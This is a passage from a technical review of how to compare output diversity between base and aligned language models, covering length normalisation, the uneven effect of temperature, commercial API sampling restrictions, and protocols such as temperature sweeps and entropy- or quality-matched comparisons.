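The Diversity Decile controls for length by ranking each story against others with the same word count. Deshpande and colleagues collected 800,000 stories from Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-2-7B, covering 40,000 prompts, and grouped them by exact word count. Within each group, they computed the nine thresholds that divide the scores on a chosen index, such as the type-token ratio, into ten equal parts. A new story's rank, from 0 to 9, is the number of thresholds it exceeds for its length. If a 90-word story scores higher than 65% of the 90-word stories in the collection, its rank is 6. A 140-word story with a lower type-token ratio could also rank 6, because 140-word stories usually score lower.

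The researchers then average the ranks over all test stories and subtract the average rank measured before training. After training on matched pairs, Olmo-2-7B's average rank rose on every diversity index except Maas.

The Diversity Decile needs no formula for how a score changes with length, so it can work with any index. But a rank only compares a story's diversity with that of others of its length in the collection, which contains stories by two aligned models on one task. The method would be hard to use on a base model and its aligned version if their lengths barely overlap. In a collection drawn from both, most 40-word outputs would come from the base model and most 400-word outputs from the aligned one. Outputs would then be ranked mainly against others from the same model, so both models would rank near the middle however much they differed in diversity.

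### Results on creative tasks and human judgments

*Diverse, not Short* tested the models on four tasks at T = 1: listing ten unrelated words, inventing a persona, thinking of unusual uses for an object, and writing a story around three given words. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. DSI is the average distance between the words of one text, except in the object task, where it is the distance between the object and its proposed uses.

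| Task and measure | Before training | After DivPO | After matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words, DSI | 0.754 | 0.755 | 0.764 |
| Unrelated words, share distinct | 46% | 46% | 49% |
| Personas, distinct first names | 65% | 61% | 69% |
| Personas, distinct cities | 33% | 31% | 42% |
| Personas, distinct occupations | 41% | 39% | 49% |
| Uses for objects, DSI | 0.888 | 0.884 | 0.888 |
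| Stories, DSI | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.858 |
| Stories, n-gram diversity | 2.855 | 2.932 | 2.962 |
| Stories, ArmoRM quality | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.141 |

The persona task is the most direct test of per-prompt diversity, because it counts the different answers among 100 responses to one prompt, and the answers are too short for length to matter much. The share of distinct cities fell from 31% to 27% for Olmo-2-7B and rose from 35% to 39% for Olmo-2-13B. With 100 responses, differences this small could easily be chance.

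The gain in n-gram diversity after training on matched pairs is more convincing than the one after DivPO. Stories grew longer after training on matched pairs, which should lower the score, while they grew shorter after DivPO. On DSI, training on matched pairs produced a statistically significant gain in stories for both Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-2-7B, while DivPO's change was not significant. The test treated 70 stories as independent although they came from only seven prompts, so it probably overstates the certainty. DSI also tends to favour longer texts, and Deshpande and colleagues warn that long stories may score high mainly because of their length, so length may explain part of the DSI gain from matched pairs.

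Four people, two of whom had worked on the study, compared 280 pairs of stories and chose the more diverse one in each. The model trained on matched pairs won 50% to 72% of its comparisons with the original model, depending on the judge, and 52% to 73% of those with DivPO. One of the two outside judges preferred it in 65% of comparisons with the original model and 73% of those with DivPO, while the other had almost no preference.

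The judges read the stories at their natural lengths. Stories from the models trained on matched pairs were 25% to 39% longer than DivPO's, and a longer story has more room for new words and ideas. The human judgments therefore do not show how much of the preference would remain at equal length.

### Penalising changes in length during training

Researchers who train the model themselves can use the training objective to hold output length steady. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward variety among ten stories written for the same prompt. A judge model labelled each story's genre, tone and style, and the reward was higher when the labels were evenly spread and the character names differed.

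They observed that this kind of training can make stories shorter, so they added a penalty:

penalty = max(0, 1 − L / L_avg)

L is the story's length in words and L_avg is the original model's average, 481.2. A story half that long gets a penalty of 0.5. With this penalty, the trained model averaged 483.6 words. Two exponential penalties worked less well, with averages of 366.3 and 410.0 words.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos control length in training because they think normalising judge-based scores for length is unreliable. The vocabulary formula predicts how the number of distinct words grows with length, but nothing comparable predicts how the genre a judge assigns to a story would change if the story were twice as long.

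With length matched, the mean pairwise distance for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.125 to 0.226, compared with 0.297 for human stories written for the same prompts. However, the match covers only the average length. The penalty is zero for any story longer than the average, so it doesn't stop stories from growing. The researchers also applied the penalty only to their own method. One rival method had a slightly higher distance, 0.236, but only 1.7% of its stories were complete. All stories had a limit of 700 tokens, or a little over 500 words, and many of the incomplete ones had probably reached it.

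A training penalty cannot help with models that already exist, which rules it out for most comparisons between published base and aligned models.

### Variation in length as diversity

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos acknowledge that variation in length can itself be a form of diversity. Fixing length removes the length term from the total entropy that Cheng and colleagues measure. With outputs capped at 4,000 tokens, this term cannot exceed log 4,000, or 8.3 nats, which is small compared with the total entropy of 445 nats for a story by the base version of Qwen3-8B. But total entropy counts every choice of token, and readers probably notice most of those choices far less than a large difference in length.

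Training can narrow the variation in output length with little change in the average. On the prompts that invite harmful replies, Yang, Klein and colleagues found that responses averaged 67.5 tokens for the base model and 66.5 for the RLCD model, but the standard deviation fell from 89.1 to 28.8. Part of the base model's spread may come from failing to stop, which few users would value as variety. Lengths can also vary less when the prompt is more specific. Kambhatla and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's response lengths varied most without a persona, less with a brief persona and least with a detailed one.

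## Why the same temperature does not treat base and aligned models alike

The same temperature can affect a base model and its aligned version differently, because its effect depends on the probabilities it acts on, and post-training changes those probabilities. Setting both models to the same temperature can be easier than getting outputs of equal length from them, but it does not ensure a fair comparison.

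### Two distributions under the same settings

Suppose a base model and an aligned model each have four possible next tokens. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the aligned model gives them 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The table shows each model's effective number of options (the exponential of the entropy). The last column is the base model's number divided by the aligned model's, computed before rounding.

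| Setting | Base model | Aligned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| T = 1 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| T = 2 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

With a top-p of 0.95, the base model can still sample all four tokens, because it takes all four to reach a total probability of 0.95. The aligned model's most likely token reaches 0.95 alone, so the model always picks it. At 0.9, the base model loses only its least likely token.

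If one token is r times as likely as another at T = 1, it is r^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. The aligned model's first token is 97 times as likely as each of the others at T = 1 but only about 10 times as likely at T = 2, so its probability drops from 0.97 to 0.77. The base model's largest ratio falls from 4 to 2, but its tokens were already fairly close in probability. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 therefore nearly doubles the aligned model's effective number of options and adds only 8% to the base model's. The change in temperature alone shrinks the gap in effective options from threefold to 1.7-fold.

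The base model gains so little partly because the example has only four tokens, so its effective number of options can't exceed 4, whereas real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose the base model also has 10,000 rare tokens that share 1% of the probability, while the original four share the other 99% in the same proportions. Its effective number of options is 4.1 at T = 1 and more than 4,000 at T = 2, where 84% of draws come from the rare tokens. This enormous increase would come from the text becoming incoherent, the problem that led Holtzman and colleagues to truncate the distribution.

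A formula shows how entropy responds to a small change in temperature:

dH/dT = Var(u) / T³

Here Var(u) is the variance of the tokens' raw scores, weighted by their current probabilities. At T = 1, the rate is 0.18 for the four-token base model and 0.61 for the aligned one. The variance is zero when all tokens are equally likely, and it approaches zero when one token has almost all the probability. If the aligned model's first token had a probability of 0.99999 and the other three shared the rest equally, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would increase the model's effective number of options only from 1.00 to 1.04. Temperature can therefore have a large effect on a moderately concentrated distribution but very little on an extremely concentrated one.

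Two distributions with the same effective number of options at T = 1 can also respond differently to temperature. A distribution over two equally likely tokens has an effective number of 2 at every temperature, whereas one with a single likely token and many rare ones can have an effective number of 2 at T = 1 but much more at T = 2.

### Branching factor before and after alignment

Yang and colleagues measured this narrowing in real models by comparing base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They sampled 50 outputs per prompt at T = 1 with a top-p of 0.9. The tasks were answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, writing without certain banned words, writing news articles and stories, and continuing strings of random tokens. The branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token, was roughly two to five times higher for the base models.

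The largest gap they highlight is between a branching factor of 12 for base models and 1.2 for aligned ones. Their abstract places these values at the beginning of the outputs, while an appendix describes them as averages, so they are better read as the extreme of the range than as a typical result. The ratio reached 10 for the random strings and was smallest for OLMo-2, another family of open models. Alignment still had a larger effect on the branching factor than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

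The gap also depends on how far post-training has gone. In story writing, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model by 42.3%, and preference optimisation reduced it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. In a separate set of public models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference optimisation lowered it to 2.17. Because the reductions vary so much, no fixed adjustment to the temperature could make every aligned model comparable with its base version.

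Alignment also makes branching factor fall faster early in an output. A single temperature therefore acts on a different distribution near the start of an answer than it does a few hundred tokens later, and the change between the two differs from model to model.

Longer outputs explain only part of the aligned model's lower branching factor. On the knowledge questions, Yang and colleagues compared Llama models trained to reason at length with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. When they cut the outputs to the same length, the reasoning models had the lower branching factor at every length, including the shortest. This comparison is between two kinds of aligned model, but it shows that training can narrow the distribution from the first tokens.

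The effect of a temperature on a base model may also depend on whether the prompt or the first few words already read like an assistant's answer. In another experiment, Llama-3-70B, a base model, wrote most of each answer, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word whenever the base model's most likely token had a low probability. These few words, mostly near the start, were enough to lower the base model's branching factor.

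Yang and colleagues advise against comparing raw branching factors across model families because tokenizers split text differently. They also computed these factors after top-p truncation. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, a similar limit hid more uncertainty in base models than in aligned ones, so the gap at T = 1 without truncation could be larger than two- to fivefold.

### How sensitive each model is to decoding settings

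If an aligned model has few plausible next tokens, changing the decoding settings should affect its output less. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring accuracy on 200 science and mathematics questions, using 64 trials and prompts with five worked examples. The table gives the accuracy at their default setting and at the most random one.

| Model | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, no truncation | Relative drop |
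|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |

The difference is clearest in the 70-billion-parameter pair. Both models started at about 78%, but the base model lost 14.5 percentage points and the aligned one lost 2.6. Yang and colleagues describe the drop for aligned models as typically under 10%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 12.5 points, compared with 17 for its base version.

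In the table, the same move to a more random setting lowers the base model's accuracy more than the aligned models'. A diversity comparison at T = 1 without truncation therefore compares a base model that is making many more mistakes than usual with an aligned model that is working nearly as well as before, and some of the base model's extra variety will be errors. The accuracy figures don't directly show that the aligned models' wording or ideas stayed the same, because a model can reach the right answer every time through differently worded explanations.

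At low temperatures, the gap in branching factor can almost disappear. In a majority-voting experiment, Yang and colleagues sampled answers to the science and mathematics questions at T = 0.6 with a top-p of 0.9. The branching factor was 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its aligned version. For the 8-billion-parameter pair, the figures were 1.35 and 1.31. The researchers note that a lower temperature reduces the branching factor and complicates comparisons with their main results. The task probably contributes too, since a worked solution to a multiple-choice question allows less variation than a story does.

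The models still behaved differently at T = 0.6. When Yang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers and scored one answer per question, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 27.8 for the 70-billion-parameter base model and 16.4 for the aligned one. The two would have seemed almost equally varied if judged only by their branching factors.

### A temperature sweep in board games

Temperature can also widen the gap between two models. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) had language models play tic-tac-toe and three variants of it. Their temperature experiment compared Qwen3-8B with a version they had trained further on one optimal move for each board position. They call the first model "base", but it is the released, instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. Both models had already gone through post-training, so the experiment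 shows how additional fine-tuning changes the response to temperature.

Sha and colleagues ran both models at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3 and measured the entropy of move sequences in complete games. The table shows how much the entropy rose with each step in temperature, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column, the interaction, is the fine-tuned model's gain minus the released model's.

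| Step in temperature | Released model | Fine-tuned model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.727 (0.644 to 0.814) | 0.088 (0.023 to 0.148) | −0.639 (−0.744 to −0.535) |
| 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.481 (0.392 to 0.566) | 0.059 (−0.003 to 0.120) | −0.422 (−0.531 to −0.310) |

At each step, the fine-tuned model gained about 12% as much entropy as the released model. Both intervals for the interaction lie well below zero, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Over the whole range, the gap between the two models widened by 1.06. A researcher comparing them at T = 0.3 would report a much smaller loss of diversity from fine-tuning than one comparing them at T = 1.3.

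In the four-token example the gap shrank as the temperature rose, but here it grew, and the formula allows for both. The fine-tuned model probably resembles the case in which one token has a probability of 0.99999 and even a large increase in temperature has little effect. This is plausible because its training repeated the same examples 12 or 18 times, depending on the game, and marked only one move as correct for each position, even when several were equally good.

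Other post-trained models may respond more to temperature. Sha and colleagues also trained versions on every optimal move, which kept more of their diversity, but did not include them in the temperature experiment. The entropy of a whole game also depends partly on the opponent's moves, which temperature does not control directly. The result is strong evidence that narrow fine-tuning can make a model unresponsive to temperature, but weaker evidence about how a pretrained model and its assistant version compare.

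Sha and colleagues conclude that raising the temperature cannot recover the diversity lost in fine-tuning. This is a problem for anyone who wants varied outputs, and it also affects measurement. A comparison at one temperature measures each model's diversity only at that temperature, so the protocols in the next section compare models over a range of settings.

### When the stated temperature is not the real one

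In the cases so far, the software used the temperature the researcher chose. That is usually true when researchers run open models on their own computers and set every value explicitly. But developers often publish recommended settings with the weights, and some software applies them when a request omits a setting. These recommendations can differ between a base model and its aligned version, as they do for Olmo 3, so a script that doesn't set the temperature may run the two models at different temperatures without warning.

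Many aligned models are available only through a company's online service, and the company controls how that service handles temperature settings. In late 2026, users could not change the temperature of some of the most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5, like Claude Opus 4.7 before it, returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k (a limit on the number of candidate tokens) to anything but the default.

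OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that option, so users cannot control their sampling. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, so users can change the settings, but only when the model answers without reasoning first. The restriction goes back to earlier models. *GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an error message for GPT-5 mini according to which the service supports only the default temperature of 1.

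The same OpenAI rules also require developers to drop requests for token log-probabilities, which researchers need to estimate entropy or the branching factor. For these models, outside researchers can compute scores only from finished texts.

OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many developers' models, accepts sampling settings for some Claude models but ignores them without returning an error that would alert the researcher. According to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, temperature, top-p and top-k have no effect on requests to Claude Sonnet 5. Its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* describes the same treatment for Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's own service returns an error for these settings on that model.

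A researcher who tested Claude Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter at several temperatures would see the same diversity at all of them, and might wrongly take this as more evidence that aligned models are insensitive to decoding settings. To check whether the service applies the temperature setting, researchers can send the same prompt many times at a temperature of zero. The outputs should be almost identical, and if they vary as much as they do at T = 1, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

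Other services restrict the range. AWS's *Request and Response* gives a temperature range of 0 to 1, with a default of 1, for Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Researchers could not repeat the board-game experiment there, because it used temperatures up to 1.3. Anthropic says that a request to Claude Sonnet 4.5 can set either temperature or top-p, but not both. That rules out setups such as the one Karouzos and colleagues used, which fixed both.

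A service can also rescale the requested temperature. According to the documentation for the updated V3 model that DeepSeek released in March 2025, its service multiplied any requested temperature up to 1 by 0.3 and subtracted 0.7 from any higher value. A request for T = 1 therefore ran at 0.3. Comparing that service with a base model running locally at T = 1 would have confounded the effects of post-training and temperature, even though the published settings looked identical.

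Defaults can change too. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models in 2025. Researchers who left top-p out of their requests got slightly more truncation after the change, even if their code stayed the same. The new default removes only very unlikely tokens, so the effect on most scores is probably small. A study that relies on defaults should still record the date of its requests along with the model's name.

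## Ways to compare models across decoding settings

The same temperature affects a base model and its aligned version differently, so researchers comparing the two have to decide what to hold equal. The six main protocols for this comparison can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

| Protocol | What it holds equal | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Same temperature | The number set in the software | The setting has a different effect on each model |
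| Recommended settings | Nothing; each model runs as its developer advises | One point says little about other settings |
| Temperature sweep | The range of temperatures tested | The result depends on the range and on the scores |
| Matched entropy | Average randomness | The randomness can lie in different places |
| Matched quality | Average quality | The quality score can favour one model's style |
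| Acceptable outputs only | The standard an output must meet | The result depends on that standard |

### The same temperature for both models

The simplest protocol uses the same temperature and top-p for every model, draws the same number of outputs from each and compares the scores. It needs no tuning and is easy to repeat. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used it to study reinforcement learning that rewards a model only when an automatic check confirms its answer. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions whose only post-training was this reinforcement learning, sampling both at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

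They chose a temperature of 0.6 because the base model's performance dropped at temperatures above 1, while the trained model's stayed fairly stable. Both models work well at 0.6, so the choice suits a study of problem solving, but it doesn't make them equally random. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, average output entropy at T = 0.6 was about 0.47 for the base model and 0.22 for the trained one.

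As the board-game experiment showed, the size of the gap also depends on which temperature the researcher chooses.

### Each model at its recommended settings

Running each model as its developer recommends shows what a typical user gets. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3-8B and its Instruct version at default settings on open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each request they drew ten outputs, grouped those with equivalent meaning, and counted the groups. They scored quality with a reward model, which predicts human preferences.

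The base model averaged 8.13 groups and a quality of 1.28, while the aligned model averaged 2.58 groups and a quality of 7.62. The base model's 3.15-fold lead in diversity and the aligned model's 5.95-fold lead in quality don't mean much as ratios. Ten outputs can form at most ten groups, so the diversity ratio could not have exceeded 3.88 whatever the base model wrote. The quality ratio depends on where the quality scale starts. Reward models usually learn from which of two responses people prefer, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 5 to every score would leave those differences unchanged but cut the quality ratio to 2.01.

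The two default-setting points also don't show whether the aligned model could match the base model's variety at a higher temperature, which is the main question. If it could reach eight groups with a quality of 5, there would be little reason to use the base model for these requests. If its quality fell below 1.28 before it reached eight groups, the base model would be the better source of varied outputs.

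### A full sweep and the quality-diversity curve

A temperature sweep answers that question by testing many settings for each model:

1. Choose a quality score and a diversity score.
2. Sample from each model at every temperature in a range, with the same prompts and the same number of outputs.
3. Plot each setting as a point, with diversity on one axis and quality on the other, and join the points for each model.
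4. Compare the curves at equal quality or at equal diversity.

The method grew out of a dispute about generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a text generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from human writing. Researchers had reported that GANs wrote better text than ordinary models trained to predict the next word. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) varied the temperature of the ordinary models and found that they offered the better trade-off between quality and diversity. A GAN could look better at one setting because it had given up diversity for quality, which an ordinary model can also do at a lower temperature.

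*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) then used the approach to compare decoding methods. All the methods performed about equally well when diversity was the priority, but nucleus sampling did best when quality mattered more.

An invented example shows what a sweep across decoding settings can add to a comparison between a base model and its aligned version. Each cell gives the average quality out of ten, followed by the number of different ideas in ten outputs.

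| Temperature | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0, 4.0 ideas | 8.0, 1.5 ideas |
| 1.0 | 2.5, 8.0 ideas | 7.5, 2.5 ideas |
| 1.5 | 0.5, 9.8 ideas | 6.0, 5.0 ideas |
| 2.0 | 0.1, 10.0 ideas | 1.0, 8.0 ideas |

At T = 1, the base model gives more than three times as many ideas as the aligned model. But the aligned model at T = 1.5 gives more and better ideas than the base model at T = 0.5. With linear interpolation between the points, the aligned model has higher quality up to nearly seven ideas, and the base model does beyond that. A writer who wants five usable ideas would do better with the aligned model at a high temperature, but this isn't visible from a comparison at T = 1 alone.

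Wang and colleagues define two single-number summaries for comparing models' curves. Coverage is the area under a model's curve, and Dominance is the share of the Pareto frontier that a model contributes. The Pareto frontier is the set of points where no tested setting gives more diversity without losing quality. In the table, each model contributes three of the six frontier points, so they tie on Dominance. But all of the base model's points have a quality of 2.5 or less, and few users would want those outputs. The weakness of Coverage is that it changes with the range of temperatures tested and the zero point of the quality scale.

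The choice of scores matters too. Wang and colleagues pair each of eleven diversity scores with each of two quality scores, which gives 22 curves per method, and look for gains that hold across them. A sweep also requires that the researcher can set the model's temperature, which rules out several of the commercial services described in the previous section.

### Temperatures that equalise entropy

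Another protocol adjusts one model's temperature until both models have the same average entropy, then compares them on another measure, such as the range of ideas or the problems solved. If the aligned model still does worse, lower randomness cannot fully explain the gap.

Yue and colleagues ran this test with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. This measures coverage, because a model with a small chance of solving a problem will probably succeed given enough attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 5%, while the trained model solves A on 90% and B on 0.1%. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's pass@k is 45% and the base model's is 7.5%. With 128 attempts, the base model reaches 99.9% and the trained model only 56%, because it now rarely solves B.

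The real results followed this pattern. On held-out problems from one mathematics benchmark, training raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

To find out whether lower entropy caused the trained model's narrower coverage, Yue and colleagues kept the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, at T = 0.6 and raised the trained model's temperature until the two had about the same entropy. On AMC23 this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They conclude that lower entropy explains only part of the narrower coverage.

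The model with the raised temperature still ran below T = 1, so it was not producing the incoherent text that very high temperatures cause. More likely, training had made some correct lines of reasoning very improbable, and a modest rise in temperature did little to bring them back. The test covers only one small model trained for mathematics, and because the base model ran at T = 0.6, it doesn't compare the two models' full distributions at T = 1.

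Two models can also have the same average entropy but differ in where their randomness lies. Suppose one model chooses between two solution methods with equal probability, then always words the chosen method the same way. Another always uses the same method but chooses between two equally likely wordings of its first sentence. Both have a total entropy of 0.69 nats, but only the first varies how it solves the problem.

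### Matching the entropy of the training data

In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) compared a model with its training data instead of with another model. They gave open models such as OLMo the first few tokens of texts from their training data and compared the continuations with the real ones. Their score extends the Vendi score by subtracting the entropy of the prompts from the joint entropy of the prompts and continuations. The exponential of this difference can be read as an effective number of continuations. For OLMo, it was 339 for the training data and 297 for the model's continuations at T = 1 without truncation.

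The researchers then found that a temperature of about 1.9 closed the gap. The next table compares text generated at this temperature with the training data and with the researchers' correction. The correction draws ten continuations per prompt at the original settings and gives more weight to underrepresented ones. Precision is the share of generated text that falls within the estimated range of the training data. The last column measures how improbable the text is under a separate language model, given the same prompt.

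| Text | Precision | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.000 | 4.679 |
| OLMo at T ≈ 1.9 | 0.930 | 4.938 |
| Reweighted continuations | 0.979 | 3.713 |

Although the text sampled at a higher temperature had the right amount of variety, about 7% of it fell outside the range of the training data, and it was less probable than real text.

The likelihood results support the correction less than Wu and Farnia suggest. They treat a lower value as better, but the aim was to match the training data. The heated text is 0.26 above the training data's value, while the reweighted text is 0.97 below it, which makes the reweighted text the worse match and more predictable than what people wrote. Precision is therefore the stronger evidence against heating.

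The entropy score was still 219 when OLMo always picked its most likely token, even though the model then gives only one continuation for any prompt. Much of the score must therefore come from differences between prompts that the subtraction fails to remove. A temperature of 1.9 matches the training data on this score, but may not match the variety of continuations that a single prompt allows.

### Why heating adds entropy without restoring coverage

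Raising the temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, whether it is a good alternative or a mistake. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, analysed the consequences with two quantities. With P as the target distribution of good text and Q as the model's distribution, they define

precision = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x))

recall = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ)

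The sums run over all possible texts x, and λ sets how strict the comparison is. With a very large λ, precision is the share of the model's output that has nonzero probability under the target. With a λ of 0.5, a text counts as fully covered in recall if the model gives it at least half its target probability.

A one-token example shows how these quantities respond to temperature. Suppose ten tokens are acceptable and equally likely in the target. The model gives five of them a probability of 0.18 each and the other five 0.018 each, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 10,000 unacceptable tokens. The table uses a very large λ for precision and λ = 0.5 for recall.

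| Temperature | Effective number of options | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 1.0 | 7.7 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 1.1 | 9.9 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 | 29 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 172 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 3,627 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The target has ten equally likely options, and the model matches that entropy at about T = 1.1. At that temperature it still covers only 71% of the target, because it gives five good tokens too little probability. Raising the temperature further helps a little, but recall never gets much above 0.75. At T = 2 the model has 3,627 effective options but lower recall than at T = 0.5, because most of the probability has gone to mistakes.

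The general theorem of Verine and colleagues puts a ceiling on precision at any temperature T:

precision ≤ (A / V^L) × exp(ZL / T)

A is the number of acceptable texts of L tokens, V is the vocabulary size, and Z is the largest gap between any two of the model's raw scores in the same context. The upper bound on recall is the same expression divided by λ.

The proof starts from softmax, which divides each token's exponential by the sum of the exponentials of all V tokens. Each term in that sum is at least the token's own exponential divided by exp(Z/T), so no token can have a probability above exp(Z/T)/V, and no text of L tokens can have a probability above (exp(Z/T)/V)^L. Adding this limit over the A acceptable texts gives the ceiling. As the temperature rises, exp(Z/T) approaches 1 and the ceiling falls towards A/V^L, the share of all possible token sequences that are acceptable, which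 is close to zero for all but very short texts.

The theorem explains what happens at very high temperatures better than at ordinary ones. If 20 of 30,000 tokens are acceptable at each step and Z is 20, the ceiling on precision is above 1, and so has no effect, until the temperature exceeds about 2.7. For lower temperatures, Verine and colleagues worked out a simplified case in which the model matches the target except at two positions. At one it gives some acceptable tokens too little probability, and at the other it gives some probability to unacceptable ones. Precision fell steadily as temperature rose. Recall commonly rose to a peak and then fell below its value at T = 1, as in the table.

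One argument is that a model should learn broad coverage in training, since lowering the temperature can then improve its precision. If an aligned model has lost coverage, raising the temperature is a much less promising way to restore it. This argument assumes a known target distribution, which comparisons of base and aligned models usually lack. Some of what the aligned model no longer writes may also be text nobody wanted.

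Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, asked four models to answer open questions as members of demographic groups and compared 100 responses per group with those of real members. Higher temperatures narrowed the gap in variety without removing it. GPT-4's responses passed the human level of word-sequence diversity only at T = 1.4, where the text was close to incoherent.

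### Temperatures that equalise quality

Researchers can match models on quality instead of entropy. They tune each model's temperature until the average quality scores are equal, then compare diversity. This shows which model gives more variety to a user who needs a certain level of quality. Researchers who have already run a temperature sweep over the right range can read the result off the quality-diversity curves.

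Lowering the base model's temperature may not bring its quality close to the aligned model's. In the WildChat comparison, the base model had a quality of 1.28 at its default setting, against 7.62 for the aligned model. If the gap can't be closed this way, the researcher would have to raise the aligned model's temperature until its outputs were as poor as the base model's, and would learn only which model's outputs vary more when both write badly.

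Average quality scores can also hide different mixtures of good and bad outputs. If one model writes ten outputs that each score 5 and another writes five that score 9 and five that score 1, both average 5. The second model will probably look more diverse, partly because its bad outputs differ from its good ones.

Matching models on quality is only as reliable as the quality score. A reward model trained on people's preferences between assistant responses may score text in an assistant's style above equally good text in another style. That would overstate the aligned model's quality, so the researcher would have to raise its temperature further to reach a match, making the model look more diverse than it should.

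### Counting only acceptable outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, build quality into the diversity score. Their basic measure is the number of different acceptable outputs divided by the number of outputs drawn, so garbled text doesn't raise a model's score, however varied it is.

The approach was tested on 108 open-ended programming tasks, each describing only the inputs a program would receive. A program counted as acceptable if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test. The standard for acceptability needs no human or AI judge, but it is low, since a program that always returns zero would pass.

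In a temperature sweep of three Llama-3.1 models, the average distance between code embeddings made the base model look the most diverse, although very few of its programs were acceptable. A score that accounted for validity was lower at very low and very high temperatures than at moderate ones. Researchers can therefore compare models at the temperature where each scores best.

Preference-tuned models scored higher than base models on this measure, mainly because more of their programs worked. But when Shypula and colleagues looked only at the acceptable programs, those from the preference-tuned models were less varied, which a single combined score doesn't show.

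Part of the preference-tuned models' lead comes from how the score combines quality and variety. For their main analysis, Shypula and colleagues average over pairs of outputs, because a simple count depends on how many acceptable outputs there are. For stories, the score of a pair is

distance = quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

Here an AI judge rates both the quality of the outputs and their similarity. Suppose quality is either 0 or 1, and a base model and an aligned model each write ten stories. The base model writes four acceptable stories with an average distance of 0.8 between them, and the aligned model writes nine with an average distance of 0.3. A pair adds to the score only if both stories are acceptable, which is true of 6 of the 45 possible pairs for the base model and 36 for the aligned one. The scores are therefore 0.11 (6/45 × 0.8) for the base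 model and 0.24 (36/45 × 0.3) for the aligned one. For a given average distance, the score is roughly proportional to the square of the share of acceptable outputs.

The pairwise score for programs can also count failures as diversity. It gives a pair 0 if both programs fail or if both work and do the same thing, and 1 otherwise, including when only one works. Suppose one model writes ten working programs, five that do one thing and five that do another. A second model writes five identical working programs and five that crash. For each model, 25 of the 45 pairs score 1, so both get 0.56, although the second has produced only one distinct working program. The simple count gives the first model 0.2 and the second 0.1. The formula for stories also avoids the problem, because it gives zero to any pair with an unacceptable output.

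### Unequal tuning and the dispute over min-p

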